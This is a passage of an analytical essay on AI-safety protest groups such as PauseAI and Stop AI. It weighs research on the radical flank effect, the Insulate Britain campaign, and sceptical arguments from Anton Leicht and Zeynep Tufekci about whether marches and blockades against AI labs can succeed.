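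These studies measured votes and public opinion in the United States after protests across the country. They don't show that a few hundred people in one city can change a company's research. They are more relevant to PauseAI's strategy of using protests to show politicians how many voters care than to a demand addressed to Amodei. There have also been far too few AI marches to compare those held in the rain with those held in dry weather.

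Stop AI's blockades also raise the question of whether a movement's more extreme wing helps or hurts its moderates. Researchers call this influence the radical flank effect. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments in which people read an invented newspaper article about a movement that was non-violent, violent or a mixture of the two. In Britain, 485 participants read about a campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the United States, 455 participants read about opponents of fracking, and a radical flank reduced support for the radicals. Both effects depended on how much readers identified with the activists.

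The British result may not apply to PauseAI, because the radicals in the experiments were violent, while Stop AI's members sit in doorways. Participants also reported only whether they would join or donate, and many people who say they would do so never do. If the result does apply, a blockade by Stop AI could make a lawful PauseAI march look more reasonable. The American experiment is closer to San Francisco and less encouraging.

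Insulate Britain's campaign fits the result of the British experiment. The group blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked it, and the group itself declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. But Transformer reported that the research organisation Social Change Lab credits the blockades with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups made progress that led to policy changes. A pause on AI would be harder to win this way, because insulation is a popular policy and countries don't compete over it as they do over AI.

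PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, opposes disruptive direct action. He told the newspaper whose report Formosa Deportiva reposted that it is "extremely counterproductive", would provoke "an immune response" from society, and would let the labs dismiss all their opponents as criminals. The danger is greater if people confuse sit-ins with violence, such as the attack in September 2026 on Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, where vandals smashed windows and sprayed "burn the data centers". However, any damage the radicals did had not stopped people from joining the more moderate PauseAI, whose best recruiting week came five months after the attack on Sam Altman's home and only weeks after Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for a blockade.

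### The sceptical case

The writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 against trying to build a mass movement for AI safety. He expected crude slogans to dominate it and its unworkable proposals to confuse the policy debate. He also thought a popular campaign would expose reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters", as quoted by Transformer. On this view, even a well-attended protest can do harm, for example by making an official less willing to meet a researcher with a careful plan.

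In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that digital tools let people organize enormous marches quickly, without the years of meetings and shared work that earlier movements needed. She says those years taught activists how to make decisions together and change tactics, so a movement that stages a march of the same size today may be much less able to do either.

The marches on Anthropic have been too small to create much of an illusion, but her argument applies to them in other ways. Thirteen groups could sign up for the July march without agreeing on much beyond the route and the main demand. When Trazzi called a protest at short notice in September, only about two dozen people came. PauseAI's 681 sign-ups are similar, because a frightened person can fill in a form in a minute, and PauseAI then has to find them something to do. Stop AI lost both of its founders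 in its second year.

Activists reply that small movements can grow suddenly. Waging Nonviolence (2025) points to the teenager whose placard set off school strikes around the world, and to Extinction Rebellion's disruption of London in 2019, after which Parliament adopted the language of a "climate emergency". These examples show that rapid growth is possible, but they are little help in judging how often it happens, because the many protests that never grew are mostly forgotten.

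Trazzi's answer is more practical. He told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company by getting noticed immediately, returning every day and "actually being annoying". Regular protests would also build some of the experience that Tufekci thinks quick marches lack. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which a few people started and which overcame powerful economic interests. But Britain took 20 years to end its slave trade after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and roughly another 30 to abolish slavery itself. Kaufmyn, by contrast, thought in November 2025 that extinction might be one to three years away.
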